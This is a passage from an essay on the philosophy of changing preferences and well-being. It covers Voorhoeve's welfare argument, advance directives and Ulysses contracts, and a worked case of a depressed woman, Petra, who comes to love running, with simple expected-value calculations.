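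If we always use the preferences the man has at the time, becoming a banker improves his life from 0.8 to 1, and his earlier wish to remain the sort of person who cares about art is given no weight. Using his original preferences throughout makes him worse off as a banker, even if he is delighted with his life and sees nothing wrong with how he came to have it. Voorhoeve thinks averaging the two would not solve the problem. If the man had been an artist for thirty years and a banker for ten, an average might imply that evening classes in art would do him good, although he now sees no point in them. Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of things that people with different values can recognise as good, such as health, leisure and success in their main projects.

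Most changes of taste don't raise this problem. Voorhoeve describes a woman who cares only about pleasure and whose favourite food changes from fish to meat. She can judge both dinners by the pleasure they give, because that standard has not changed. Clara could do the same if she wants only to enjoy her dinner. The problem arises when the standard by which people judge their preferences changes too.

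### Deciding in advance

Some legal and medical arrangements let people decide in advance which of their preferences others should follow. In an advance directive, a person says what medical treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. In a Ulysses contract, a person asks others to hold them to a decision even if they later object, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. A man with bipolar disorder might ask his psychiatrist to admit him to hospital when he becomes manic, whatever he says at the time. The doctors of the Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease did something similar by having him choose while his stimulator was off.

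If the man with bipolar disorder has regretted every previous episode, he has good evidence that he will later approve of the contract. A woman who writes that she doesn't want antibiotics if she develops severe dementia can't get such evidence, because she won't recover and look back. If she later seems content, listening to the radio and enjoying her meals, her doctors have to choose between her written wishes and her present contentment. Voorhoeve sets aside changes that result from damage to a person's reasoning, which he thinks might discredit the later preferences. But it isn't obvious that her enjoyment of the radio matters less because her brain is damaged.

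Sometimes it matters whether a person discovered a preference she already had or acquired a new one. Suppose a cyclist writes in an advance directive that she would rather die than live with paralysis. Two years after an accident paralyses her, she is glad to be alive. She may have been wrong about how much she would enjoy reading, her friends and her work if she could no longer cycle. If so, her directive rested on a mistake she might have corrected by talking to people with paralysis. But perhaps only cycling mattered to her then, and she came to care about the rest after the accident. In that case, the directive accurately expressed what she wanted, and her later happiness doesn't show she was mistaken.

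She might also have known that she would probably become happy, and still have refused to become someone who no longer cared about cycling. In that case, telling her again how content other people were would not have addressed her objection.

### Petra takes up running

Petra has been depressed for six years. In January she starts taking an antidepressant, and in February she joins a running club for beginners. By June she runs four times a week and says she loves it. The table shows what one would learn from each test.

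| Test | What happens | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Watching her choices | She used to refuse to run and now runs often | Fits both discovery and change |
| Expectation | Beginners tend to end up liking running more than she expected to | Some change, unless she was too pessimistic |
| Stopping the tablets | She recovers, stops taking them and still loves running a year later | The tablets are not sustaining the preference |
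| Stopping the club | It closes for August, and she finds running alone dull | Company is part of what she likes |
| Learning the cause | She learns that running has not lowered her blood pressure, as she had believed, and carries on | She does not run because of that belief |
| Earlier likings | Her sister predicted it, because Petra used to love dancing and hill walking, but she hated cross-country running at school | Evidence on both sides |
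| Approval beforehand | In January she hoped never to become a person who talks about running | She did not want the change |
| Approval afterwards | She is delighted | She is glad of it now |

The expectation test is less decisive than it looks. In January Petra gave herself a 0.2 chance of enjoying running. She valued taking it up at +10 if she enjoyed it and −5 if she didn't, so her expected value was −2. According to the club, eight in ten people who finish its course love running, which gives an expected value of +7. But half of the beginners drop out. If none of those come to love it, only four in ten beginners do, and the expected value is +1. The remaining difference of 3 might mean that the club changes people, or that Petra was too gloomy about her chances, as one would expect of someone with depression.

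She seems to like running with other people more than she likes either running or company by itself. Her boredom in August might suggest that she runs only for the company, but she would turn down Chapman and Gneezy's magic button if it gave her an evening with the same friends and no run.

Her sister's prediction fits this well, because Petra used to go dancing and walking with friends. At school she had run alone, in the rain, usually in last place. Most likely, she had long enjoyed exercise in good company, and depression had stopped her from feeling that enjoyment. The antidepressant probably helped her recover it, and the club gave her a new way to get it. Her fondness for running itself may well be new, since she would rather run with these friends than walk with them, and nothing she liked before January suggested she would.

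Petra's approval is better evidence of whether the change was good for her than of whether it was a discovery. Suppose that in January she valued a life with running at 6 and a life without it at 9, and that she now values a life with running at 20. If she had never joined the club, she would still value a life without running at 9. On Pettigrew's method, with a weight of 1/4 for her later self, joining was worth 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 20 = 9.5, slightly more than the 9 for staying at home. With a weight of 1/5, it was worth 8.8, slightly less than staying at home.

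But this calculation treats the 6 as an accurate report of what Petra wanted in January. If she already had a taste for running and did not know it, the 6 was a mistake, and she should correct it instead of averaging it with the 20. If the club gave her the taste, the 6 was right at the time and should count. So she needs at least a rough idea of how much of her love of running is new before she can decide how much weight to give the 6.
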